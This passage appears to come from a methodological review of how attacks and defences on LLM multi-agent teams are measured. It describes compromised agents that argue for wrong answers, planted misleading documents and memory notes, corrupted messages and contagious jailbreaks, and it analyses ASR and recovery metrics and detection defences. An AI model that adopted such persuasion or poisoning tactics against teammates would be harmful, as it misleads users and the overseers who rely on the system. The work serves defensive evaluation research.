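Evaluators first need to confirm that the software made the intended change. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks every affected step in the record of a run with the type of fault and an identifier. These marks are enough to confirm the faults it lists, such as delays and network errors. If the attack is supposed to produce a wrong answer, someone also has to check that the answer is wrong.

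In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) checked the compromised agent's first answer. Their main results include only attackers that reliably opened with a readable wrong answer. They left out an attacker running on Gemini 2.5 Flash because it gave no readable answer in 189 of 786 cases (24%), where it kept rechecking its work until it reached its length limit. In about half of those cases it had still mentioned the intended wrong answer, so the honest agents may have picked it up. When the researchers kept only the questions on which the attacker had committed to a wrong answer, the honest agents' behaviour looked much the same. They needed this check to know that the failure had done little harm.

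Attacks through documents fail more often. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent that had read a false passage gave the intended wrong answer at its first turn in 30% to 64% of debates, depending on the model and task. The rate was this low even though the researchers had kept only passages that two other models judged misleading.

Suppose a planted document misleads an agent in half the runs, and accuracy falls by 5 points overall. If the other runs are unaffected, accuracy falls by 10 points in the runs where the agent was misled. The 5-point drop is the average effect of planting the document, while the 10-point drop measures how much a misled agent reduces its team's accuracy. A paper can report both, but the clean accuracy used to calculate the second must come from the same questions on which the attack succeeded. Agents probably resist best on questions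 they find easy, so the successful attacks include a larger share of hard questions.

Results also depend on whether the attack material was screened in advance. On the two tasks with two possible answers, passages that passed the screening lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as passages that failed it. The debates used only passages that passed, so their results reflect unusually effective misinformation.

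### Settings that change the result

Two papers can use the same attack and benchmark and still run quite different experiments. The number of agents is the most basic setting, yet Yang and colleagues found an exact figure in only 18 of the 44 evaluation works they audited. The number of compromised agents can also be unclear. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* compromises one agent per round, which could mean the same agent throughout or a different one each time. In a two-round discussion, the second reading would mean two compromised agents instead of one.

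Position also matters. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, honest agents that disagreed with the misinformed one adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each round, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Huang and colleagues usually placed the faulty agent among those doing the work, such as the coder, and had another agent deliver the final result. When they moved the fault to an agent that assigns the work, the share of programming tasks solved fell from 29.3% to 25.3% in one system and from 26.8% to 22.0% in another. With 164 tasks, each drop is only about seven or eight tasks, so these differences are suggestive at best.

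More rounds give an attacker more chances to persuade the other agents. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on undefended teams of 20 to 80 agents succeeded more often as the discussion went on. Nilayam and colleagues ran five rounds but based their main comparisons on the first revision, because later changes combine the attacker's direct influence with the effects of earlier changes.

The baseline can also depend on which rounds are compared. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas et al., 2024) measures the fall in accuracy from the first round to the last. If the adversary's wrong answer already counts in the first round, it lowers accuracy in both rounds, and the difference shows only the effect of the discussion. If the drops cited earlier were measured this way, persuasion may explain more of them than was implied by the voting arithmetic.

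Accuracy under attack depends heavily on whether the honest agents know that something may be wrong. Huang and colleagues did not tell theirs. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, a single sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when all three agents had read the false passage and voted, and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. The warning did not detectably lower accuracy when the passage was true. A warning this effective is a defence, so a paper that includes one in its standard instructions isn't measuring attacked accuracy as defined here.

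Experimenters also have to decide what the attacker knows. Nilayam and colleagues altered the correct answer to each question to produce a plausible wrong one for the compromised agent to defend. A real attacker seldom has the answer key. Suppose the compromised agent in the five-agent vote doesn't have it either, and the questions are yes-or-no. Like the others, the agent is right 80% of the time, but it votes against whatever it believes, so it votes for the right answer on 20% of questions. The team's overall accuracy is then 85.0%, compared with 81.9% when the agent has the answer key. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* tested the effect of background knowledge by giving its adversary web text relevant to the question, which made the attack more effective in most cases.

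Finally, a paper must say whether the compromised agents' answers count toward the score. Shi and colleagues attack three of eight agents and score the team as correct if at least half of all the agents are right. If the three compromised agents are always wrong, at least four of the five honest agents must be right. If the honest agents are independent and each is right 80% of the time, this happens on 73.7% of questions. Applying the same rule to the same answers, but counting only the honest agents, would give 94.2%. Nilayam and colleagues leave the compromised agent out of their counts, so their figures can't be compared with figures for a whole team.

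### Choosing the comparison

If the attacker runs on a different model from the rest of the team, the result can be compared with the original team or with a team that has an honest agent running on the attacker's model. Nilayam and colleagues started with three agents that all ran on Llama-3.1-70B and gave them hard competition maths. They then replaced one with an agent that ran on gpt-oss-120b and was honest in some runs and adversarial in others. By the last round, the honest agents' accuracy was 42% in the original team, 71% with the honest replacement and 22% with the adversarial one. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with the original team and by 49 compared with the team that had an honest replacement. The larger figure is the relevant one if an attacker takes over an agent that the team already uses.

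Removing the compromised agent shows how much accuracy is lost because a good contributor is missing, and how much because a bad one does harm. The table gives both losses for the five-agent vote. Its figures rest on the earlier assumption that a compromised agent that can talk to the others infects one in eight of those that start out right, and on a further assumption that discussion among honest agents doesn't affect accuracy.

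| Team | Accuracy | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest agents | 94.2% | |
| Four honest agents | 89.6% | 4.6 points from losing a voter |
| Four honest and one compromised, no messages | 81.9% | 7.7 points from the hostile vote |
| Four honest and one compromised, with messages | 65.2% | 16.7 points from persuasion |

A paper that reported only the first and last rows would show a drop of 29 points but not its cause, which matters for choosing a defence. For example, ignoring the compromised agent's vote wouldn't correct the honest agents it had already persuaded.

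*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* separates the effects of voting and discussion in real models. For each three-agent debate, the researchers also had the same model answer three times independently and took the majority answer. They included the false passage in as many of these runs as there were misinformed agents in the debate. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this simple vote, and on moral judgement questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. The debating team had looked robust mainly because two uninformed agents could outvote the misinformed one. When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate did better than the independent answers for two of the models on every task, by up to 24 points with voting.

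The same paper includes a placebo control. Passages that were irrelevant or had no content changed a single agent's accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception of 19, while relevant false passages lowered it by 12 to 43 points. Longer instructions alone therefore can't explain the drop in accuracy.

Testing a single agent under the same attack shows whether working as a team reduces or increases the damage. This comparison works well for a corrupted question or a planted document, but it makes little sense for a hostile team member, because a single agent that always gives wrong answers would score zero. The single agent also needs instructions comparable to the team's. On one set of factual questions, switching a lone Llama-3.3 agent to the debate's general instructions lowered its accuracy from 64% to 53%, before it exchanged any messages with other agents.

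Huang and colleagues compared their teams with a single agent that was not under attack. Without faults, the teams scored about 5 points higher on average, and a faulty agent could erase that lead. This comparison helps a user decide whether a team is worth the risk, but it doesn't show whether teams are easier to attack than single agents.

Debate is harder to compare with independent voting because it uses more tokens. The three-agent debates in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for three independent answers. One debate therefore uses roughly as many tokens as 30 independent answers. If one of 30 independent voters is compromised and the others are each right 80% of the time, the majority is almost always right. If ten are compromised, it is right 71.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for three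 voters with one compromised. A comparison at equal token use has to state whether it keeps the number or the share of compromised agents the same.

Even without an attack, teams are often no more accurate than a baseline that receives more computing. *PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons between teams and baselines that either took several samples from a model or had a matched budget. The team was no more accurate than the baseline in 352 of them (74%). Only 114 of the comparisons, from two studies, matched the budgets.

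Controls of this kind are still uncommon in security research. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, 21 of the 44 works studied an attack that could also be tried on a single agent, and six of them made that comparison. The other 15 showed that their attacks succeed against teams, but the same attacks might have succeeded just as often against one agent. Thirty-six works, including some of those 21, studied an attack with no meaningful single-agent version, such as one that depends on collusion. A suitable control for such an attack keeps the team and changes the relation between agents that the attack exploits, for instance by removing a connection, and 12 works did something like this.

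## What counts as a successful attack?

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a stated set of cases in which an attack achieves a stated effect. Papers choose different cases and effects, so the same answers can produce very different rates.

In an invented run, five agents answer 100 questions, and one of the agents is compromised and always wrong. Without the attack, the team answers 90 questions correctly. Under attack it answers 72 correctly, because 22 of its right answers turn wrong and 4 of its 10 wrong answers turn right. Of the 28 wrong final answers, 15 are the answer the attacker was pushing. The agents debate for three rounds, and in each round the four honest agents give 400 answers between them. They get 104 wrong in round one, 144 in round two and 130 in round three.

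| What counts as success | Formula | ASR in this run |
|---|---|---|
| The team gives the attacker's chosen answer | Matching final answers ÷ all questions | 15/100 = 15% |
| A right answer turns wrong | Right answers turned wrong ÷ questions first answered correctly | 22/90 = 24.4% |
| The team gives any wrong answer | Wrong final answers ÷ all questions | 28/100 = 28% |
| An honest agent is wrong at the end | Wrong honest answers ÷ all honest answers | 130/400 = 32.5% |
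| An honest agent is wrong in the worst round | The same share in the round where it is highest | 144/400 = 36% |
| Any agent is wrong at the end, including the compromised one | Wrong answers ÷ all agents' answers | 230/500 = 46% |

All six rates describe the same attack on the same team. None of them equals the fall in accuracy, which is 18 points.

### Wrong answers and changed answers

Counting every wrong final answer as a successful attack is the simplest choice and needs only one run, but it includes six questions that the team got wrong even without the attack. A weaker team that scores 72% without an attack would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 28% under an attack that had no effect, so this rate means little without the clean accuracy.

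Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, count an attack as successful only if it turns a right answer wrong. They asked eighteen language models, each working alone, to draw conclusions from medical abstracts or decide whether a piece of code was vulnerable. They then added one misleading sentence to the evidence for the questions each model had answered correctly, and calculated how often the answer turned wrong. In a further test with debating teams, they reported the share of all final answers that were wrong, which they called team error rather than ASR.

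Because ASR counts only the questions a team first answered correctly, each team is scored on a different set of questions. Suppose a second team gets 60 questions right without an attack and loses 12 of them under attack. Its ASR is 20%, lower than the first team's 24.4%. But if none of its wrong answers turn right, it finishes with 48 right answers, compared with the first team's 72. The 60 questions are probably also easier on average than the first team's 90, which makes them harder to attack.

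Some answers would change even without an attack, because language models choose their words partly at random. If repeating the clean run turned 5 of the 90 right answers wrong, chance could explain about 5 of the 22 changes under attack. Experimenters can measure how many answers change by chance by running the clean team twice.

The number of attempts allowed can matter more than any other part of the definition. Hu and colleagues let the attacker try up to ten sentences on each question, one at a time, and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. On the medical questions, the average ASR for commercial models was 18.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with ten.

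Answers can also turn wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack, and more attempts make this more likely. An answer with a 3% chance of doing so on each attempt has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.97¹⁰). In a control with three attempts, a neutral restatement of the evidence overturned 19.5% of right answers, compared with 46.0% for the real attack. An ASR that counts any success in ten attempts should therefore be compared with a control that is also given ten attempts and scored the same way.

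A smaller problem is how to count attacks that never finish. Hu and colleagues exclude them from the main ASR, but also define a version that divides by the number of questions originally answered correctly, whether or not the attack finished. If five of the 90 attacks in the invented run had crashed without changing an answer, excluding them would raise the ASR from 24.4% to 25.9%.

### The attacker's chosen answer

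In the invented run, 13 of the 28 wrong final answers are not the one the attacker wanted. Whether these 13 count as successes depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants the team to recommend a particular product gains nothing if it recommends a different bad one, but any wrong answer satisfies an attacker who only wants the team to fail. A study of how reliable a team is should count all 28, because the user gets a wrong answer either way.

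*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as a success for the attacker only if it matches the attacker's false claim. The researchers placed up to 100 agents in an imaginary town, where the agents talk in pairs and remember what they hear. One attacker spreads false claims, for instance about which food truck is known for its tacos. The researchers then give the agents multiple-choice questions and calculate the share of answers that match those claims. They repeat the test over 150 rounds of conversation and report the highest share as the attack success rate (ASR).

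The attack success rate (ASR) can be well above zero when there is no attacker. In one town of 20 agents, where almost none started with the right information, the ASR was 29.47% without an attack. That equals 28 answers out of 95, which suggests that the researchers scored 19 agents on five questions each and left out the attacker's position. Agents guessing among five options would choose the attacker's answer about 19 times in 95. The count would vary by chance between rounds, so the highest count from many rounds would be above the average.

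When nearly all the agents in the same town started with the right information, the rate without an attacker was only 1.05%. An attack success rate (ASR) of 30% would therefore show almost no effect in the first case and a large one in the second. Any ASR based on the attacker's chosen answer needs a baseline measured without an attacker.

Reporting the ASR from the highest round also hides any later improvement. In the invented run, the honest agents correct some of their mistakes after round two, but the peak stays at 36%. Extending a conversation can raise the peak but not lower it, so an experiment with 150 rounds has more chances to record a high ASR than one with three. Men and colleagues separately report how many rounds an attack needs to reach set ASR levels, such as 20% and 30%, which helps distinguish a fast attack from a slow one with the same peak.

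### Counting agents instead of final answers

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success rate (ASR) as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. This measures how far an error has spread, even if the team still votes for the right answer. The share alone doesn't determine how often the team is wrong, because that also depends on whether the agents make their mistakes on the same questions.

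Suppose the team in the invented run needs three correct votes, so it loses a question whenever at least two honest agents are wrong. If exactly two honest agents are wrong on each of 65 questions, the team loses all 65. If all four are wrong on 10 questions and one is wrong on each of the other 90, the team loses only 10. In both cases, the honest agents give 130 wrong answers, so the ASR is 32.5%.

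Like team accuracy, agent-level rates depend on whether the compromised agents' own answers count. If they do, and those agents are always wrong, the ASR is 20% with one compromised agent in five and 37.5% with three in eight, even if no honest agent is misled. A reader who assumed that the rate covered only honest agents could mistake this for evidence of persuasion.

Counting the compromised agent's own answers also favours defences that remove or replace agents. If a defence replaces that agent with an honest one that errs as often as the others, the ASR in the invented run falls from 46% to 32.5%, even if no other agent changes its answers. Zhou and colleagues' defence replaces suspected attackers, and the definition in their main text doesn't exclude attackers from the count. A fall in their ASR could therefore come partly from the replacement itself.

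In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) tested whether a compromised agent could get other agents to do something harmful. They left out cases where the compromised agent could carry out the harmful action itself, since success would then be trivial.

In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test attacks that plant false notes in the agents' memories. They count only honest agents' final answers towards the ASR, and only when the agent retrieved a planted note and then failed the task. This definition differs from the one in *INFA-GUARD*, even though Yijin Zhou is a lead author of both papers.

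The extra condition excludes failures in which the agent never retrieved a planted note. It doesn't prove that the note caused the remaining failures, because some of those agents would have failed anyway.

### Why ASR and accuracy do not add up to 100%

Attack success rate (ASR) equals 100% minus attacked accuracy only when it is defined as the share of all questions that end in a wrong final answer. In the invented run, attacked accuracy is 72%, but subtracting one of the other rates from 100% would give a figure from 54% to 85%, depending on the rate.

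When ASR is the share of right answers that turned wrong, calculating attacked accuracy also requires the clean accuracy and the share of wrong answers that turned right. In the invented run, clean accuracy was 90%, 24.4% of the right answers turned wrong, and 40% of the wrong ones turned right. Attacked accuracy was therefore 0.9 × 0.756 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 72%. Hu and colleagues report both shares for their debating teams because a final score alone would not show how many answers changed in each direction.

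Agent-level rates can overlap with team accuracy. Xiong and colleagues warn that their two main rates, the ASR just described and the defence success rate, may sum to more than 100%. The defence success rate is the share of tasks on which enough honest agents are right. With five honest agents, three must be right. If the other two retrieved planted notes and failed, the team still counts as successful, but the two agents' failures count towards the ASR.

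On common-sense questions, for example, undefended teams running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had a defence success rate of 68.3% and an ASR of 37.7%, which add up to 106%. The term "defence success rate" is confusing because these teams had no defence. The 68.3% is their accuracy under attack, judged by the honest agents' answers.

The ASR and the share of tasks a team gets right can also add up to far less than 100%. Xiong and colleagues tested a filter that screens stored notes before agents read them. On tasks in a set of simulated apps, with teams running gemma-4-31B, the filter cut the ASR from 68.8% to 0.3%, but accuracy barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Judged by ASR alone, the filter was almost perfect, yet the teams still failed about three-quarters of the tasks. In a separate test without an attack or a defence, teams running the same model got 75.1% right. The filter may have blocked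 useful notes along with the planted ones.

Comparing the two rates can also show that they count different things. For one defence on GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues report an ASR of 14.2% and a majority-vote accuracy of 71.7%. A majority vote can fail only if at least half the agents are wrong, so losing 28.3% of the votes requires at least 14.15% of the agents' answers to be wrong. If both rates counted the same answers, nearly every lost vote would have to be an exact tie, and the agents would have to make almost no mistakes on the other questions. More likely, the rates are calculated over different agents or with different rules for unclear answers.

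### When a language model judges the answers

When a script can't easily check an answer or an action, researchers often ask a language model to decide whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) then also depends on that model's mistakes.

Nöther and colleagues compared a model judge with a set of rules that searched the agents' actions for keywords. On 100 randomly chosen runs, the rules matched human reviewers' verdicts 98% of the time, and the model judge matched them 80% of the time. The judge often marked attacks as failures when they had succeeded in a slightly different form from the one planned. In one example, the plan was for an agent to send a message asking for credit card details. The agent's message asked for payment information instead, and the judge recorded a failure.

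These were tests of harmful actions, and comparing a quiz answer with a key should be easier. But a judge that misses successful attacks makes a team look safer than it is, as the GPT-4o-mini judge described earlier did by passing faulty programs.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and count a failed attack as a success. Let a be the true ASR, m the share of successful attacks that the judge misses, and f the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The measured ASR is then a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

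Suppose m and f are both 10%, and a defence cuts the true ASR from 28% to 2%. The measured ASR falls from 32.4% to 11.6%, a drop of 20.8 points instead of 26, and most of the remaining 11.6% consists of false alarms. False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed, because the judge then has many more failed attacks to misclassify. The judge's errors can therefore make a good defence seem unable to reduce ASR below about 10%.

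The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate with and without the defence. That may be wrong if, for example, the defence makes agents write longer or more cautious answers. Human reviewers can test the assumption by scoring a sample from each condition and measuring their agreement with the judge separately for each, since a single figure for all the runs could hide a difference.

The choice of judge can also favour some teams. Xiong and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to judge every team, including those whose agents ran on the same model. Models often share mistakes, so this judge might be more likely to accept a wrong answer from those teams. They set its temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its verdicts but doesn't make them more accurate. Two of their five benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a script could have checked at least those final answers.

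A judge that reads the whole debate may be persuaded by the compromised agent's arguments for the same reasons the honest agents were. Researchers can avoid this by giving the judge only the final answer and the answer key. This is harder when success depends on earlier steps, such as whether an agent used a planted note.

### Naming what was counted

Attack success rate (ASR) is the most common security measure in the literature that Yang and colleagues reviewed. Of the 44 evaluation works they audited, 13 calculated ASR themselves, but they counted different events over different sets of cases. An ASR of 60% may therefore refer to different events in different benchmarks. Yang and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare, rank or combine ASR figures unless their definitions match.

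They propose that researchers name the unit they count, as in "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR". They suggest "per-principal" for a rate that counts agents, because they call a participant in the system a "principal". Researchers should also define the event that counts as success, explain how they verified it, and report performance on ordinary tasks separately. Separate reporting would have exposed the problem with the memory filter.

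Naming the unit would clear up only some of the confusion. In the invented run, the rates of 15%, 24.4% and 28% are all based on the team's final answers, so all three are per-run rates if each question is a separate run. But they differ in which event counts as a success, and the 24.4% also covers a smaller set of questions. A complete label for it would be "per-run ASR, right answers turned wrong, out of 90 questions first answered correctly, one attempt each", which would fit more easily in a caption than in a column heading.

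A single rate for the whole pipeline also doesn't show how far a failed attack spread. An attack that the first agent rejects counts the same as one that misleads several agents before the last agent catches the error, even though the pipeline came much closer to giving a wrong answer in the second case. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring each stage separately when a paper makes claims about how an attack spreads.

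Xiong and colleagues report the share of planted notes retrieved from memory that got past the defence and into an agent's instructions, and the share of honest agents that received at least one. On tasks with tools, they also ask the agents which tool they would use and count how often the agents choose the harmful one. Readers can then tell whether the attack success rate is low because the notes never reached the agents or because the agents read them and weren't misled.

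Researchers could also publish every agent's answer to every question in every round, with and without the attack. Readers could then calculate all six rates in the table and compare them with results from other papers that use any of the same definitions.

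## What counts as recovered accuracy?

Developers add a defence to win back accuracy that an attack has taken away. The retention ratio, defended accuracy divided by clean accuracy, compares the defended team with the same team before anyone attacked it. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence wins back:

recovery fraction = (defended accuracy − attacked accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy)

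Recovered accuracy can mean the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a defence restores. This is 0% if the defence makes no difference and 100% if the team returns to its clean accuracy. A paper that reports recovering "95% of accuracy" could be using this measure, or it could mean that the team's accuracy under attack, with the defence in place, is 95% of its clean accuracy.

In the five-agent vote described earlier, accuracy was 94.2% before the attack and 81.9% under it. The hypothetical defence that always mutes the malicious agent raised accuracy to 89.6%, which is a retention ratio of 95.1% but a recovery fraction of 62.5%.

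Some researchers use "recovery" to mean a team's return to coherent operation, whether or not its answers are right. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) measures how long that return takes.

### When the two measures disagree

Suppose a team's clean accuracy is 90%. A weak attack lowers it to 87%, and a useless defence leaves it there, for a retention ratio of 96.7%. A strong attack lowers the same team's accuracy to 40%, and a good defence brings it back to 80%, for a retention ratio of 88.9%. The useless defence has the higher retention ratio, but its recovery fraction is 0%, compared with 80% for the good defence.

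The retention ratio and the recovery fraction are related through u, the undefended team's retention ratio, which is its attacked accuracy divided by its clean accuracy. If the recovery fraction is F, the defended team's retention ratio is u + F(1 − u). The two measures almost agree when an attack removes nearly all of the team's accuracy, because u is then close to 0. When an attack does little damage, u is close to 1, so the retention ratio is also close to 1 whatever the defence does.

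The recovery fraction has the opposite weakness. It divides by the damage from the attack, so it becomes unstable when the damage is very small. Huang and colleagues tested a mild version of AutoInject, which altered a fifth of the faulty agent's messages and a fifth of the lines in each. MAD, a team of two debaters and a judge, solved 100 of the 164 HumanEval tasks under this attack and 102 without it, so its retention ratio was 98% with no defence. If MAD solved one more task by luck with a defence in place, the recovery fraction would be 50%. If it solved three more, the fraction would be 150%.

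The same attack raised the score of MetaGPT, a team modelled on a software company, from 82 tasks to 86. A defence that lowered the score to 84 would also have a recovery fraction of 50%, even though it made the team less accurate.

These unstable values can distort an average. Suppose a defence recovers 24 of 30 lost points on each of four benchmarks. On a fifth, the attack lowers accuracy by one point, and accuracy happens to rise by three points with the defence. The average recovery fraction is then 124%. Dividing the total gain by the total loss is safer, and here gives 99/121, or 82%.

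*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has a small gap of this kind, though it applies the same formula to numbers instead of right and wrong answers. Ten agents in a ring tried to agree on a value between 0 and 1 while some of them sent false values. Without a defence, the honest agents ended an average of 0.1251 away from where they would have been without the attack. With the defence, the distance was 0.0129, a reduction of 89.7%. The paper's headline figure is 90.24%, probably because it averages the agents' separate percentages.

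An "improvement" in percent can be hard to interpret because it may be in percentage points or relative to the starting value. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) reports that its defence improved task success by an average of 36.76% over no defence. The paper's average success rate under cooperative attack is 30.33%, so the rate with the defence would be 67.1% if the improvement is in percentage points and 41.5% if it is relative. In either case, calculating how much of the damage the defence undid also requires the clean accuracy.

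### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues also tested two ways of repairing a team's work. The Challenger adds to every agent's instructions a direction to question the results it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages, checks them for errors and corrects them.

They tried both on HumanEval with Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents in which an analyst plans the program, a coder writes it and a tester checks it. The coder was the faulty agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

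| | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| AutoTransform (rewritten instructions) | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| AutoInject (corrupted messages) | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

AutoTransform lowered the team's accuracy by 32.9 points, and the two repairs together restored 31.7 of them. The paper's headline figure of 96.4% recovery comes from these two numbers. In whole tasks, the attack lowered the score from 125 to 71, and the repairs raised it to 123.

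The headline figure, 96.4% recovery from AutoTransform, is the highest of several possible ones. Against AutoInject, the same pair of repairs recovered 32.9 of 35.3 points, or 93.2%. The choice of clean accuracy also matters a little. With both repairs running and no attack, the team scored 76.8%. Using that score as the clean accuracy lowers recovery from AutoTransform to 94.6%, a difference that comes from a single task.

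The right clean accuracy to compare against depends on the question. A user deciding whether to install the defence wants to know how close the team gets to its original accuracy. A researcher measuring how much damage the attack still does should compare the defended team with and without the attack. These comparisons can give very different results. The imaginary defence in the five-agent vote recovers 62.5% of the original accuracy loss, but 100% when measured against its own clean accuracy, because it scores 89.6% both with and without the attack.

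It is less clear which repair works better. Against AutoTransform, the Inspector alone recovered 95% of the lost accuracy and the Challenger 83%. Against AutoInject, the Inspector recovered 76% and the Challenger 88%. Huang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about which repair suits which attack.

The paper's abstract describes the 96.4% as a share of the "errors made by faulty agents", but the figure measures the net change in accuracy, which can differ from that share. In the previous section's invented run of 100 questions, the attack turned 22 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Suppose a defence raises accuracy to 86%, a recovery fraction of 78%. The defended team might have kept the 68 right answers that survived the attack, restored 12 of the 22 that turned wrong, and solved 6 of the 10 questions that the clean team got wrong. The defence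 would then have restored only 55% of the lost answers, and its other gains would have come from questions that the attack had not harmed.

A single agent running GPT-3.5, the team's backbone model, solved 58.4% of HumanEval tasks. Under AutoTransform, the undefended team scored 15 points lower. The repairs recovered 31.7 points, but almost half of that gain only brought the team level with the single agent. A user could have had the same benefit by using one agent instead of the team.

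### SentinelNet's 95%

Feng and Pan say in their abstract that SentinelNet "recovers 95% of system accuracy from compromised baselines". Elsewhere they report recovery of about 80% after the detector first blocks agents and about 95% after it blocks agents again, and in their conclusion they write "up to 95%". They don't give a formula for calculating recovered accuracy.

One study tested teams of eight agents, three of them adversarial, with six attacks on six benchmarks. Under a persuasion attack, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round of debate. Accuracy without an attack was 97% to 98%. With 97% as the clean level, the teams retained 93% of their accuracy. If 70% is the attacked accuracy, the defence recovered 20 of the 27 lost points, a recovery fraction of 74%. Under AutoInject, accuracy rose from 74% to 86%, which by the same calculations gives 89% retention and 52%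 recovery.

The 95% is therefore probably a retention ratio from one of the more favourable results. Third-round accuracy ranged from 83% to 94% across the attacks, which is 86% to 97% of the clean level.

Even the 74% depends on treating 70% as the accuracy of an undefended team. Feng and Pan track the defended team from one round to the next, so the 70% appears to be that team's accuracy in round one. They don't report how accurate an undefended team would have been.

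The defended and undefended teams might have the same accuracy in round one, if the detector had not yet had time to affect the answers. But the defended team's 90% comes from round three, so it should be compared with an undefended team in round three. By then the adversaries might have persuaded more agents, or the honest agents might have corrected one another. If the undefended team had fallen to 60%, SentinelNet's recovery fraction would be 81%. If it had risen to 80% through debate alone, the fraction would be 59%. The defended team's improvement over rounds could come from the defence, from more discussion, or from both.

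Feng and Pan also don't say whether SentinelNet was running during the tests without an attack. Because it blocks a fixed number of agents in every round, defended clean accuracy could be lower than clean accuracy, and readers need to know which one the 97% to 98% represents.

### Removing agents or repairing them

SentinelNet blocks the agents it suspects, whereas the Inspector corrects their messages and lets them continue. *When Agents Go Rogue* compares the two approaches. Its own method, AcMAS, monitors activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. AcMAS records the average activations of agents in normal runs and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average. It then pushes the flagged agent's activations back towards the average and has the agent answer again.

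G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, the two rival defences in the paper, look for suspicious patterns in who sends what to whom and block the agents they flag. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, CSQA (common-sense questions) and HotPotQA (questions that require agents to combine facts from several documents). Recovery fractions, calculated from the paper's figures, are in brackets.

| | GSM8K | CSQA | HotPotQA (exact match) |
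|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.8% | 98.9% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 9.0% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| BlindGuard (removal) | 58.1% (67%) | 73.5% (69%) | 33.2% (50%) |
| G-Safeguard (removal) | 63.9% (74%) | 78.9% (76%) | 35.5% (54%) |
| AcMAS (repair) | 81.3% (98%) | 98.6% (99.6%) | 61.9% (99.7%) |

Repair looks almost perfect here, and removal leaves between a quarter and a half of the damage. However, AcMAS also uses a different detector. On GSM8K, that detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed culprits and false alarms, was 0.95, compared with 0.71 for G-Safeguard and 0.56 for BlindGuard. Removal would presumably have done better with the better detector.

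In one test on HotPotQA, the researchers kept AcMAS's detector but removed the agents it flagged instead of repairing them. The task completion rate fell from 98% to 68%, and the attack success rate rose from 5% to 15%. This is good evidence for repair, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for the version without it. The 68% and 15% also match G-Safeguard's results on HotPotQA exactly. This is surprising because AcMAS's detector has far fewer false alarms, so it should have removed fewer honest agents and allowed the pipeline to complete more tasks.

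The task completion rate is a poor substitute for accuracy because it counts any final answer, right or wrong. On GSM8K, AcMAS completed every run but got 81.3% of the answers right. G-Safeguard completed 90% of runs and got 63.9% right, so if both figures cover the same runs, about 29% of its final answers were wrong. An undefended team could complete every run by giving the attacker's answer each time. The paper leaves the completion rate for undefended teams blank.

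Removal seems to recover less accuracy in teams of specialists. G-Safeguard's detector was about equally accurate on the three benchmarks, with F1 scores from 0.70 to 0.74. But its recovery fraction was about 75% on GSM8K and CSQA and only 54% on HotPotQA, where each agent had its own job.

The paper illustrates the problem with a question about the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. One agent names Tolkien, another looks up his birthplace, Bloemfontein, and a third concludes that the country is South Africa. An attacker plants a note saying that Tolkien was born in England. If a defence removes the agent that read the note, the last agent has no birthplace to work with and the team can't answer. Repair lets the second agent look again, but it helps only if that agent already knows the right birthplace or can find it in another document, because correcting an agent's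 reasoning doesn't supply a fact that the attacker has deleted.

The attack in the table is also unusually destructive. The paper compromises up to 40% of the agents and says it generally averages results over attack levels, starting from none. With five equally weighted levels, the runs with no compromised agents would bring average GSM8K accuracy to 16.6% even if every other run failed. The reported 9.0% must therefore come from a narrower set of runs, which the paper doesn't identify. Repair may have less of an advantage over removal when most honest agents still answer correctly.

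### What a defence costs

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a "multi-agent security tax", in which tighter monitoring and control reduce harmful behaviour but also make teams worse at their work. The recovery fraction leaves this tax out because it uses only the original clean accuracy and the accuracy in runs with an attack.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If attacks affect a share q of questions, the defence gains (defended − attacked accuracy) on those and loses (clean − defended clean accuracy) on the rest. It breaks even when

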